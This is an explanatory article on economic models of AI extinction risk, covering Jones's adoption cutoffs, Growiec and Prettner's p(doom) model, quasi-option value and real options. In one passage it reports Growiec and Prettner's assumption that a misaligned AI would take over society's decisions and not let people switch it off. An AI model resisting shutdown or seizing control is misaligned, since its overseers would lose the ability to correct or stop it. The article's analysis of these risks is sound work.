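# Learning, irreversibility and the value of waiting in economic models of AI risk

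## How one-shot models decide whether to adopt dangerous AI

Economic models of AI risk treat advanced artificial intelligence as a technology that could make people much richer but could also kill them all. They measure both outcomes in terms of human welfare to work out how much danger a society should accept in return for faster growth. In some of the best-known models, called one-shot or static models, society decides once, based on what it believes today, and can never revise the decision. Critics reply that real societies can wait. Waiting may show how large the danger is or give engineers time to reduce it, and extinction cannot be reversed. Sequential models allow for this by letting society decide at several dates, using what it has learned in between. Economists have built several such models for AI since 2023, drawing on an older theory of irreversible choices, which permanently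 remove options.

Much of this work starts from two small models by Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford. He presented them in May 2023 at Markus' Academy (2023), a Princeton lecture series, and circulated a working paper that November. *American Economic Review: Insights* published the final version as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). Jones uses the models to study when society should continue the rapid progress of AI and when it should stop it.

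### Utility, discounting and hazard

In these models, a social planner, an imagined authority, chooses the policy that maximises total human welfare. Welfare is based on utility, a number for how good life is at a given level of consumption. When the outcome is uncertain, the planner maximises expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero, so a policy with a 90 percent chance of survival has nine-tenths of the value of the same policy without the danger.

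Future welfare usually counts for less than present welfare. At a discount rate ρ, utility t years ahead has weight e^(−ρt), and a constant utility u that lasts forever adds up to u/ρ.

The results below depend heavily on curvature, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists write it as γ (some use θ). When γ = 1, utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare and the total can rise without limit. When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, and a society that is already well off is fairly close to it.

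The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Under a constant hazard δ, the probability of surviving T years is e^(−δT). At a hazard of 1 percent a year, the probability of surviving 40 years is 67 percent.

### How long to run a dangerous technology

Suppose a society has an AI that makes consumption per person grow at rate g for as long as it runs, with a constant extinction hazard δ while it runs. The planner chooses only T, the years of use. Consumption ends up at c = c₀e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, then simplifies: all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and the survivors enjoy the new level of consumption for ever. With N people, the planner maximises

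e^(−δT) · N · u(c₀e^(gT)) / ρ.

The solution comes from asking what one more year of use would do. It adds a chance δ of losing everything, and everything is worth u(c) per person. It also raises consumption by a fraction g, which is worth g · c · u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one extra unit of consumption. The planner goes on until the loss has caught up with the gain, and that happens where

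v(c) = g/δ, with v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) · c).

The left side, v(c), is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States, where a year of life is worth around $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000. The right side is a benefit-cost ratio for the AI. When γ is 1 or more, v(c) rises as people get richer, so each further year of using the AI puts more valuable years of life at risk.

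Population and the discount rate both drop out because they multiply the loss and the gain equally. A planner who cares a great deal about the future would therefore choose the same T as one who hardly cares. This result follows from the model's simplifying assumption that nothing happens later.

Jones assumes that the AI lifts growth to 10 percent a year, compared with the 2 percent that Americans have averaged over the past 150 years. Jones tries hazards of 1 percent and 2 percent and calls both "completely made up".

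With logarithmic utility and the 1 percent hazard, the ratio g/δ is 10, so the planner runs the AI until the value of life, v(c), has risen from 6 to 10. Because v(c) rises with the logarithm of consumption, an increase of 4 requires consumption to grow by a factor of e⁴, about 55, which takes 40 years at 10 percent growth. The planner therefore accepts a one in three chance of extinction over those 40 years.

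If the hazard doubles from 1 to 2 percent, the ratio falls to 5, which is already below 6, so the planner never uses the AI. Doubling the hazard thus changes the model's recommendation from four decades of use to none, and nobody can say today which of the two values is closer to the truth.

The curvature of utility, γ, matters nearly as much. If the hazard stays at 1 percent and γ rises to 2, the value of life increases linearly with consumption, so a 57 percent gain in consumption is enough to raise it from 6 to 10. The planner stops after four and a half years, having accepted a 4 percent risk of extinction. At γ = 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, having accepted a 2 percent risk.

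### One gamble, taken at once

Jones's second model drops the choice of duration. If all goes well, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, but there is also a one-time chance that it kills everyone. The problem is whether people should use it, and how much risk they should accept. Jones called this "The Oppenheimer Question" in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), a talk at the International Monetary Fund.

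Here consumption grows over time, people are born and die, and the planner discounts. The danger still falls in a single instant, at adoption. If U₀ is total discounted welfare without AI and U₁ is welfare with an AI that worked out well, the planner adopts whenever the extinction probability is below

1 − U₀/U₁.

When γ = 2, yearly utility in Jones's calibration is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's. Utility therefore has a ceiling of 7, and 1/c is the shortfall from it. The effective discount rate is 2 percent, made up of 1 percent for impatience net of births and 1 percent for ordinary mortality, so living at the ceiling forever would be worth 7/0.02 = 350. Without AI, consumption grows at 2 percent a year, the discounted shortfall adds up to 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25, and welfare is 325. With AI, the shortfall shrinks at 10 percent a year and adds up to about 8, so welfare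 is about 342 if people survive. Because faster growth raises welfare by only about 5 percent, adopting AI is worthwhile only if the chance of extinction is below 4.9 percent.

Even a singularity with infinite consumption from the first day only removes the remaining shortfall, raising welfare to 350 and the cutoff to 7.1 percent.

The planner accepts more risk if AI also lengthens life. If AI halves mortality from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, the effective discount rate falls to 1.5 percent. The ceiling is then worth 467, total welfare is about 458, and the planner accepts a 29 percent chance of killing everyone. Jones explains that mortality and extinction are "in the same units" because both are chances of dying. A reduction in one therefore offsets an increase in the other directly, without depending on the utility of consumption, which flattens as consumption grows. The table gives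 the cutoffs for each case.

| Curvature γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Caring more about future generations makes a planner more cautious only when AI leaves mortality unchanged. In Jones's infinite-consumption case with γ = 2, lowering the impatience term from 1 percent to −0.45 percent reduces the cutoff from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. If AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the cutoff from 30 to 91 percent. Part of that increase depends on assuming a fixed birth rate, so that fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In Jones's version with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling the length of life doubles the population, and a utilitarian planner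 would accept an extinction risk of up to 50 percent.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) also ask how much immediate risk a planner should take, and reach much stricter answers. They assume that transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than humans, takes over society's main decisions. In their simplest case of misalignment, there is some probability that the AI's goals conflict with human survival, in which case everyone dies at once. Otherwise growth rises from 1.75 percent a year to between 5 and 40 percent. At a 3 percent discount rate and 30 percent growth, the highest acceptable risk is 45 percent with logarithmic utility, 0.28 percent at a curvature of 1.5, and about 0.001 percent at a curvature of 2. (The article's text gives the middle figure as 0.0028 percent, but its results table gives a probability of 0.0028, which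 is 0.28 percent.) At a curvature of 0.7, where utility has no ceiling, the planner accepts any risk short of certainty.

In both Jones's paper and Growiec and Prettner's, the planner accepts less risk when the utility function is more curved. But at a curvature of 2, Jones's planner accepts a risk of 4.9 percent, while Growiec and Prettner's accepts only 0.001 percent. Most of this gap comes from how the models value life. Jones chooses the utility function so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption. Their published cutoffs can be reproduced only if people today consume about 47,000 times that level, a figure that looks more like yearly consumption in dollars than a multiple of subsistence. At a curvature of 2, it makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption. Replacing that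 value with Jones's six, while keeping their growth and discount rates, raises the cutoff to about 8 percent. Because the very small cutoffs depend so heavily on the choice of units for consumption, they are weak evidence that almost no risk is acceptable.

### What the models hold fixed

Jones describes the first model as "essentially static", and the description fits all of these calculations because the planner chooses only once, at the start. Time does pass in some of them. In the second model, consumption grows for ever after adoption. Growiec and Prettner also study doom that arrives late. At a curvature of 1.5, with the same growth and discounting as before, their planner would accept certain extinction if it came no sooner than about 196 years after the takeover. Even then, the planner cannot stop the AI in year 50 if things look bad.

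One-shot models treat the choice of whether to adopt as final, which may be realistic after a society adopts. Growiec and Prettner expect an AI takeover to be irreversible because an AI with its own goals would not let people switch it off, so alignment has to work on the first critical try. But a society that abstains this year can normally adopt next year. One-shot models leave out this option, so the planner compares adopting now with never adopting at all.

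Jones grants in the paper's conclusion that safety work may reduce the danger, and that the best course could then be "to delay using the A.I. until the risk can be lowered". Jones adds that calculations of this kind apply once the risk can't be lowered any further. This is a fair account of what a static model is for, because any plan to wait has to end in a decision to adopt or to give up. At that last date the planner has nothing left to learn or repair and faces Jones's comparison, so a model with many dates needs the one-shot cutoff as its final step.

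The static models also isolate considerations that would be hard to see in a richer model. They show, for example, that even infinite wealth justifies little risk while a modest medical gain can justify a lot, which is not obvious in advance. They also help explain why people who agree about the danger might still disagree about what to do. The value of life rises with consumption, so poor people have more reason than rich people to gamble on growth. In *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise* (2024), an article from Stanford's business school, Jones warned that the results are neither predictive nor prescriptive and said they are meant to refine people's thinking. The planner in these models treats a 10 percent chance of human extinction as exactly as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person faces the same odds either way. Many readers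 would consider extinction worse, in which case the cutoffs should be lower.

Two months after Jones's lecture, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) wrote in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* that Jones's model and a related one by Leopold Aschenbrenner "do not feature learning about risks over time", and offered a model of gradual adoption that does. Jones's November draft cites their result that adoption can come later when its costs are partly irreversible. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, also classify Jones's analysis as one with known risks. They distinguish learning by waiting, where information arrives as time passes, from learning by doing, where it arrives only through developing or using the technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, instead object to "static settings where stagnation is perfectly safe". Houlden (2024),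 in *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, added an optional pause to Jones's framework. A coding error invalidated the first results on pausing, but with corrected code, posted in August 2025, some pause is optimal for certain parameter values.

Jones's two hazard rates show what the known-risk assumption leaves out. Suppose a planner with logarithmic utility thinks that 1 percent and 2 percent are equally likely. These equal odds are the planner's prior, the probability given to each hypothesis before seeing evidence. A planner who must decide immediately can only average over the two possibilities, and the first model then gives about seven and a half years of use and an extinction risk of about 11 percent. This policy is wrong in either case, because the planner should use the AI for 40 years if the hazard is 1 percent and never start if it is 2 percent.

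Suppose a safety test is twice as likely to turn out badly if the hazard is 2 percent a year as if it is 1 percent, and it does turn out badly. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, doubles the odds of the higher hazard, which raises its probability from one-half to two-thirds. The expected hazard is now 1.67 percent a year and the ratio g/δ is 6, exactly today's value of life, so the best length of use drops from seven and a half years to zero. One ambiguous test can therefore reverse the decision, but only if the planner sees the result before switching the AI on.

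## Why information is worth waiting for when a choice cannot be undone

The argument for waiting for information before making an irreversible choice comes from environmental economics. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry published *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty*. They considered a society that can build on wild land but does not yet know how much the wild land will be worth. All three concluded that a society that expects to find out has more reason to delay building than the usual cost-benefit calculation suggests.

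### Two planners and a tract of wild land

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the argument in its simplest form. In each of two periods, the present and the future, a planner decides whether to develop a tract of land or leave it wild. Development is irreversible, so the planner has a choice in the second period only if the land was left wild in the first. The planner knows the present benefits but not the future ones, which might depend, for example, on whether a plant that grows there has a medical use. The planner learns the future benefits at the start of the second period, whether or not they developed the land in the first.

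Let w and d be the benefits of wild and developed land today, and W and D the benefits in the future, with any discounting already included. W and D are uncertain, and E[ ] stands for an expected value, or average. Developing today is then worth

d + E[D].

The value of leaving the land wild depends on how the planner thinks about the future. One kind of planner replaces the uncertain benefits by their averages and settles today what to do tomorrow. For this planner, leaving the land wild is worth

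w + max(E[W], E[D]).

Another kind of planner expects to learn the true benefits and to choose the better use at that point. For this planner, leaving the land wild is worth

w + E[max(W, D)].

The two formulas differ only in whether averaging comes before or after choosing. Fisher admits that averaging first may seem irrational, but adds that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including Fisher, have done it.

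Suppose that wild land will bring nothing in the future, while developed land will bring either a gain of 10 or a loss of 8, with equal odds. The average is a gain of 1, so the averaging planner expects to develop eventually and does so now if that brings any extra benefit today. A learning planner who waits will develop only in the good case, so waiting brings an average future gain of half of 10, or 5. Developing today gives up that 5 for an average of 1, so it makes sense only if it brings at least 4 more today than leaving the land wild.

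That difference of 4 is the quasi-option value, the gain from keeping a choice open that is due to information expected to arrive later. In general it is

Q = E[max(W, D)] − max(E[W], E[D]).

Q can never be negative. Whatever the planner learns, the better of the two uses is worth at least W and at least D. Its average value is therefore at least E[W] and at least E[D], and so at least the larger of the two. Fisher gets the same result from Jensen's inequality, a general theorem about averages of convex functions. Q is zero only when the same use is best in every possible case, because then nothing the planner learns could change the decision.

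In examples with one possible gain and one possible loss, Q is the smaller of the gain times its probability and the loss times its probability (5 and 4 in the example above). For a given spread of outcomes, Q is therefore largest when these two numbers are equal and the averaging planner is indifferent between the two uses. Information is worth little when the planner is already nearly sure which use to choose.

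Irreversibility matters because it puts Q on only one side of the comparison. If the planner could turn developed land back into wilderness at no cost, developing today would be worth d + E[max(W, D)]. The learning planner could then correct either choice tomorrow, so only today's benefits would matter to today's choice. Because development cannot be undone, the prospect of learning favours the choice that leaves more options open, which economists call the irreversibility effect. People seem to respond to it too. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) reports an experiment that varied how much information subjects could expect before later choices. The results strongly supported Henry's prediction that people who expect more information take a less irreversible position today.

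### What quasi-option value measures

Developing now can be the right choice even when quasi-option value is positive. A. Myrick Freeman, another environmental economist, disputed in 1984 that the value is always positive. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, replied that he had confused it with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative. In the example above, if developing today brings 6 more than leaving the land wild, Q is still 4, but the planner should develop. Arrow and Fisher had already written in 1974 that "the effect of irreversibility is to reduce the benefits", which are then weighed against costs as usual.

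Fisher and Hanemann describe Q as a shadow tax, an imaginary charge on development that corrects a faulty decision rule. A planner who replaces uncertain benefits with their averages before deciding will still make the right choice today if Q is subtracted from the value of developing today. A planner who already accounts for future learning doesn't need the correction. Fisher and Hanemann therefore agree with Freeman that Q is a result of a properly structured analysis, not an input to it. In models of AI risk, the bonus for flexibility therefore belongs only in a one-shot calculation, because adding it to the results of a sequential model would count the same benefit twice.

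Fisher and Hanemann (1989), *Option Value*, estimates the size of the correction in a partly hypothetical case. Botanists had found a perennial relative of corn in a remote mountain range in the Mexican state of Jalisco, and breeders hoped to cross it with ordinary corn. The paper assumes a 25 percent chance that preserving the habitat brings any benefit, with a maximum of $6.8 billion, and a 90 percent chance that developing it does, with a maximum of $7 billion. The expected future benefits are $3.1 billion for development and less than $0.8 billion for preservation, so a planner who compared only these averages would develop at once for any positive gain today. When the planner can learn more by waiting, the chance of discovering that the averages are wrong has a quasi-option value of $328 million, and development today has to bring at least that much extra to be worthwhile.

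Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the Concept of Option Value*, distinguishes quasi-option value from the value of information, which is the rise in expected welfare from learning something before choosing instead of after. Quasi-option value measures what the information adds once the planner has left the land wild, whereas the value of information measures what it adds to the best plan available, which may be to develop immediately.

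Q and the value of information can differ a lot. If developing today is so profitable that both planners would do it, information has no value because neither would use it, but Q may still be large. If both planners would leave the land wild, the two values are equal. If only the learning planner would wait, Q is larger, because the averaging planner has a better alternative than waiting without learning. Using Q to measure what a society would gain from research may therefore overstate the gain. Hanemann warns that some of these conclusions change when the planner can develop part of the land instead of all or none.

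Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a second measure of the value of waiting for business investment. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) treats it as separate from quasi-option value. Dixit and Pindyck's measure compares an investor who can wait and learn with one who must invest now or never, while quasi-option value compares waiting and learning with waiting and learning nothing. In 1997 Fisher argued that the two measures are equivalent. Mensink and Requate later showed that this holds only in special cases, and Fisher conceded the point in 2005, as *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) recounts. One-shot AI models offer only a now-or-never choice. When economists let the planner postpone, some of the improvement may come from the later date itself, and only the rest comes from information.

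The argument also depends on where the information comes from. Arrow and Fisher assumed learning by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann defended this assumption in 1985 for wild land, because biologists can study a plant without clearing its habitat, though the research needs funding. They contrast this with oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is any. This is learning by doing, and it strengthens the case for some development. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on environmental cost-benefit analysis, points out that delay gains nothing if nobody can find the answer.

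### Giving Jones's planner the chance to learn

Jones's first model can be used to calculate the value of learning about AI. The following calculation is not Jones's own, but it uses Jones's numbers, keeps the equal odds on the two hazards, and adds a chance to find out which hazard is the true one.

Expected welfare per year is the chance of survival times logarithmic utility, which starts at 6 and rises by 0.1 with each year of use:

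e^(−δT) · (6 + 0.1T).

Never using the AI gives exactly 6. A planner who must choose T without knowing δ maximises the average over the two hazards:

½ · (e^(−0.01T) + e^(−0.02T)) · (6 + 0.1T).

The best T is where one more year of use no longer raises this average. Writing a for e^(−0.01T), the condition is

6 + 0.1T = 10 · (1 + a) / (1 + 2a).

At T = 7.5, the length of use already found for this blind planner, both sides equal 6.75. The average chance of survival is 89.4 percent, and welfare is 0.894 × 6.75, or 6.04.

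That is hardly better than not using the AI. The gain is 0.036 (before rounding), which this planner would value as much as a safe, permanent 3.7 percent rise in consumption. To get it, the planner accepts a more than one in ten chance of extinction.

Suppose the planner learns the hazard before deciding. If it is 1 percent, the 40 years of use give welfare of e^(−0.4) × 10, or 6.70. If it is 2 percent, the planner abstains and welfare is 6. Before learning which it is, the planner expects the average, 6.35.

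| True hazard | Welfare, choosing blind | Welfare, learning first | Extinction risk, choosing blind | Extinction risk, learning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 6.26 | 6.70 | 7.2% | 33.0% |
| 2% a year | 5.81 | 6.00 | 13.9% | 0% |
| Average | 6.04 | 6.35 | 10.6% | 16.5% |

Learning first adds about 0.32, equivalent to a permanent 37 percent rise in consumption. About 70 percent of this gain comes from the case where the planner learns that the AI is the safer kind and uses it for 40 years instead of seven and a half, rather than from avoiding a dangerous technology. The informed planner also accepts a higher chance of extinction on average, 16.5 percent compared with 10.6 percent for the uninformed planner. Waiting for information is therefore different from risk aversion. With logarithmic utility, this planner wants to know the hazard largely so that it can take more risk when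 the hazard is low.

How long should the planner be willing to wait? Suppose that welfare stays at 6 during the wait and that the planner discounts the future at 2 percent a year. A wait of t years followed by a fully informed choice is worth

6 + 0.352 · e^(−0.02t),

while adopting blind today is worth 6.036. The two are equal when e^(−0.02t) is about 0.102, which happens at t = 114. The planner would rather wait for any period up to about 114 years than adopt blind today. The discount rate, which dropped out of Jones's original calculation, now matters a great deal because the benefits have a date. At 5 percent, the longest worthwhile wait is 46 years.

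A wait of 114 years illustrates Hanemann's distinction. An answer that takes that long adds nothing to the value of the planner's best plan, since adopting today without it is just as good. Quasi-option value is still about 0.03, because it compares an informed choice with an uninformed one when both are made in 114 years.

The longest worthwhile wait is 114 years mostly because the blind gamble is worth so little. With equal odds on a hazard of 1 or 2 percent, the planner is almost indifferent between adopting and abstaining, which is where information is most valuable. If the planner were instead 90 percent sure that the hazard is 1 percent, the blind choice would be about 33 years of use with welfare of 6.50, and learning first would give 6.63. The longest worthwhile wait would then be only 12 years. Two people who agree on every other number in the model could therefore differ by about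 a century on how long to wait, because one is more confident that the AI is the safer kind.

### Why these figures are upper bounds

The calculation assumes that the information is free and reveals the true hazard for certain. No test could do better, so 6.35 is the highest average welfare that learning about these two hazards can produce, and real tests would produce less. Suppose the ambiguous safety test described earlier gives a bad result two times in three if the hazard is the higher one and one time in three if it is the lower. After a bad result the planner again abstains, which gives welfare of 6. After a good result the planner uses the AI for about 17 years, which gives welfare of 6.16. The average is 6.08, so the test provides about a seventh of the gain from full information. It is worth waiting up to 39 years for, or less if the planner has to pay for it.

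The planner also faces no danger while waiting. If people may die out from some other cause in the meantime, or if someone else may launch a dangerous AI, the discount rate understates the loss from each year of waiting. And the planner has full power to act on the answer. Learning that the hazard is 2 percent does not help a government that cannot stop companies and other countries from using the AI.

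Jones's simplification that all the growth and danger arrive at once also helps the case for waiting, because it makes every adoption final. A planner who could start the AI today, and switch it off if the answer turned out badly, would have a third choice between adopting blind and holding off. That planner would have to survive until the answer arrived, but might not want to wait for it. (One assumption works in the opposite direction. Consumption stands still during the wait, whereas ordinary economic growth would make waiting more comfortable.)

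### Extinction as the extreme case

A society that develops a valley it should have preserved loses the valley, but it keeps the proceeds and can learn from the mistake, change its laws and protect the next valley. Most choices that economists call irreversible similarly close off some options and leave many others. Extinction removes every later decision and makes later information useless, because nobody is left to use it. People have made cars, drugs and aircraft safer largely by studying accidents, but this cannot work for an accident that kills everyone.

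In Jones's model, wrongly abstaining from AI does much less harm than wrongly using it, mainly because the planner can still correct the first mistake. Suppose the planner believes that the hazard is 2 percent, abstains, and learns after ten years that it is really 1 percent. The planner can then start the AI, and the delay lowers welfare by 0.13. Now suppose the planner believes that the hazard is 1 percent and commits to 40 years of use, but it is really 2 percent. Welfare falls to 4.49, which is 1.51 lower than if the planner had abstained, and there is a 55 percent chance that everyone is dead. This loss is about twelve times as large as the loss from the delay. If the planner who abstained never learns the true hazard, however, the loss from abstaining is 0.70, and the gap between the two mistakes is much smaller.

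One-shot models count the loss of the whole future when humanity dies out, but they leave out the better-informed decisions that future would contain. The future is worth 6.35 to a planner who is about to learn the hazard and 6.04 to a blind planner. If some other disaster killed everyone just before the planner learned the hazard, the loss would be about 5 percent larger than a one-shot calculation would show. People in *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good, have used a broader form of this reasoning, based on option value, to argue for reducing existential risk in general, according to *Option value: an introductory guide*, a post on the movement's forum.

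Even when the risk is extinction, waiting is worthwhile only if there is something to learn. If Jones's planner already knew that the hazard was 1 percent, no further information could change the decision, and quasi-option value would be zero. The planner would start the AI today and accept a one in three chance of extinction, because waiting would only postpone the same risk.

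## Real options: choosing the moment to act

Jones's planner learns the answer on a known date, so the planner only has to decide whether to wait for it. Investors rarely have such a date. A company with a patent or an oil lease can invest this year, next year or never, and conditions keep changing while it decides. Economists call this kind of opportunity a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to take a costly and irreversible action at a time of one's choosing. The name comes from the call option in finance, which gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price.

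Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, illustrates the value of waiting with a factory that makes one widget a year forever. The factory costs $800 to build, which the firm can never recover. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal odds, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, a factory built now has an expected value of $1,100, so the expected profit is $300. Business schools usually teach students to invest whenever the expected profit is positive. But a firm that waits a year and builds only if the price has risen has an expected profit of $386 in today's money. Building now is better only if the firm would otherwise lose the chance to build.

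### How far value has to exceed cost

The widget price settles after a year, but most prices never settle. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982, published in 1986), McDonald and Siegel solved the problem for an investor who faces new uncertainty at every moment. Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book, *Investment under Uncertainty*, made their model a standard tool. McDonald and Siegel open with a plan for a canal through Everglades National Park, which resembles the choice about wild land. They assume that the government can always reverse a decision to wait, but that assumption fails if waiting also closes off something valuable.

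In the model, the project's value V rises and falls at random, and the cost I is fixed and sunk. The investor always knows V today but not what it will be tomorrow. The best policy is to pick a trigger C and invest the first time V reaches it. The investor then gains C − I, but only at some later date, if ever, so today the plan is worth

(C − I) · (V/C)^b.

The factor (V/C)^b allows both for the delay and for the chance that V never reaches C. The number b is greater than 1 and solves

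½σ²b(b − 1) + (r − δ)b − r = 0.

Here r is the interest rate and σ is the volatility, a measure of how widely V swings in a year. The payout rate δ is the income a finished project would earn each year, as a share of its value, and it measures what the investor gives up by waiting. A higher trigger brings a larger profit after a longer and less certain wait. The best compromise is

C = I · b/(b − 1).

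This trigger is always above I, so the investor should turn down some projects that would make money.

Pindyck sets both the interest rate and the payout rate at 4 percent and, in one case, volatility at 20 percent. The middle term of the equation then disappears, leaving b(b − 1) = 2, so b = 2 and the investor should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. If a project costs $1 million and is worth $1 million today, building now would earn nothing, but a plan to build at $2 million is worth $250,000, a quarter of the $1 million profit. Plans to build at $1.5 million or $3 million would each be worth about $222,000. With these numbers V doesn't grow on average, so it has only a 50 percent chance of ever reaching $2 million, and otherwise the investor never builds.

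The factor of 2 depends on the inputs. It rises to 2.76 if volatility is 30 percent and falls to 1.39 if the payout is 8 percent. McDonald and Siegel also let the project's value drop suddenly to zero, as when a rival brings out a better product. If expected growth is otherwise the same, a yearly chance of this has the same effect as raising the interest rate by the same amount. A 4 percent chance lowers the factor from 2 to 1.64.

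Higher volatility makes an option more valuable and its owner slower to use it. Pindyck uses this to explain why oil companies in the mid-1980s paid more than ever for offshore leases while spending less on developing them. Oil prices had fallen by then but had become harder to predict.

### Why only bad news counts

Ben Bernanke used the same reasoning to explain slumps in investment. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980, published in 1983), he argues that a firm should invest only if the cost of delay exceeds the size of the possible mistake multiplied by the probability that the investment will prove to be one.

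For the widget factory, waiting a year loses a sale of $100 but saves $72.7 in interest on the building cost, for a net cost of $27.3. If the price falls, a firm that has already built will have paid $800 for a factory worth $550. Waiting avoids that $250 loss, which is $227.3 in today's money, or $113.6 on average because the chance of a fall is one half. The firm should therefore wait, since the expected saving exceeds the cost of delay by about $86.

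The good price does not affect the gain from waiting. If it were $1,500 instead of $150, building now would earn $7,050 and waiting would earn $7,136, which is still $86 more. But if the bad price were above about $67, the firm would build at once. Economists call this the bad-news principle. *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"* (Maoz, 2004) proves it for a project whose profits change over many periods. Changes to profits above the level at which the firm invests do not change that level.

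For AI, the principle implies that only the benefits lost during a delay are a reason to hurry, because a society that waits can still have a great future later. Yet about 70 percent of what Jones's planner gained from learning came from good news, because the uninformed planner had to fix the years of use once and for all and could not extend them if AI turned out to be safer. Bernanke's investors, by contrast, can add to a project later, though they can never take anything back.

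Suppose Jones's planner can also start with a little use and extend it if the hazard turns out to be 1 percent. A first year of use raises yearly welfare by about 0.04 if the hazard is 1 percent and lowers it by about 0.02 if it is 2 percent. If the hazard is 1 percent, a planner who waited would catch up once the answer arrived, so starting early gains 0.04 a year only until then. If it is 2 percent, the yearly loss of 0.02 is permanent, because the added chance of extinction cannot be undone. At a discount rate of 2 percent, the next 35 years carry half the weight of the entire future, so the gain and the loss balance if the answer takes 35 years. The planner should wait if the answer will come sooner than that, and otherwise begin some use now. The longest worthwhile wait is therefore shorter than the 114 years found when adoption was final in both directions.

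### Postponement and information

Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit–Pindyck and the Arrow–Fisher–Hanemann–Henry option values are not equivalent*, divide the value of a real option into the same two parts, the $27.3 and the $113.6. The first comes from postponement alone. A firm that committed today to building next year, whatever the price, would expect $272.7 instead of $300, a loss of $27.3. The second, the quasi-option value, is the $113.6 gained by seeing the price before choosing. Subtracting the loss from this gain makes the real option worth about $86.

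The quasi-option value is larger here, but Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, show that the two values can be equal. They are equal if a firm that expected to learn nothing would also wait, and if waiting would be worth no more to it than never investing.

The value of waiting can be divided in the same way for Jones's planner. If adoption is final and learning about the danger takes ten years, information adds 0.259 to welfare and postponement subtracts 0.007. Postponement brings no gain because the danger in the model does not change over those ten years. If engineers reduced the danger in the meantime, postponement could be worth a lot even to a planner who learned nothing. The total benefit of waiting therefore does not show whether a society should spend the time measuring the danger or reducing it.

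### What changes when the loss is extinction

An investor in McDonald and Siegel's model can lose only the sunk cost, whereas a society that adopts a dangerous AI risks losing everything. This potential loss also grows as people get richer. Over 200 years of ordinary growth at 2 percent a year, with logarithmic utility, the value of a year of life in Jones's model would rise from 6 to 10 years of consumption. The planner would then refuse even the AI with the 1 percent hazard. McDonald and Siegel allow for a changing cost by applying the trigger to the ratio of value to cost, but they still assume the investor survives a bad investment.

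Financial methods also depend on market prices. If people trade widgets, Pindyck's firm can hold its option to build while selling 8.5 widgets short, so that it profits from the short sale if their price falls. Its wealth next year is then the same whether the price rises or falls, so the option's value can be calculated from market prices regardless of anyone's attitude to risk. No trade can offset the risk of extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the payout. Pindyck notes that the problem can still be solved without such trades, but that theory then provides no correct discount rate unless economists make strong assumptions about preferences. For Jones's planner, raising the discount rate from 2 to 5 percent cuts the wait from 35 years to 14.

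The formula also assumes that a project's value keeps changing, so next year's value remains uncertain however long the investor watches. The hazard of a given AI design may instead be fixed but unknown. In that case, evidence about it accumulates, and each new piece tends to change beliefs less than the one before.

In Bernanke's model of this second kind, an investor's beliefs work like an urn of marbles. The share of white marbles is the investor's estimate of how often things go well. Each good outcome observed adds a white marble, and each bad one adds a black marble. With one marble of each colour, the next observation moves the estimate from 50 percent to 67 or 33 percent. With ten of each, it moves only to about 52 or 48 percent. An investor with few marbles therefore has more reason to wait, but only if new observations will arrive soon. Bernanke writes that uncertainty that will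 not shrink soon "does not affect the investment decision".

Wide disagreement about the danger of AI therefore cannot be used as the volatility term in the formula. The rule of waiting until benefits are twice the costs need not hold for AI either, since it comes from particular values of r, δ and σ. The bad-news principle applies better to AI because it requires only that a mistake be permanent and that evidence of it could arrive before the choice is made.

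### When a series of steps is not an option

Companies often describe a project as a real option because they pay for it in stages. Adner and Levinthal object in *What Is Not a Real Option* (2004) that stages alone do not make an option. The flexibility comes from being able to stop after bad news, so a firm that would carry on regardless does not have a real option, even if it spends in instalments.

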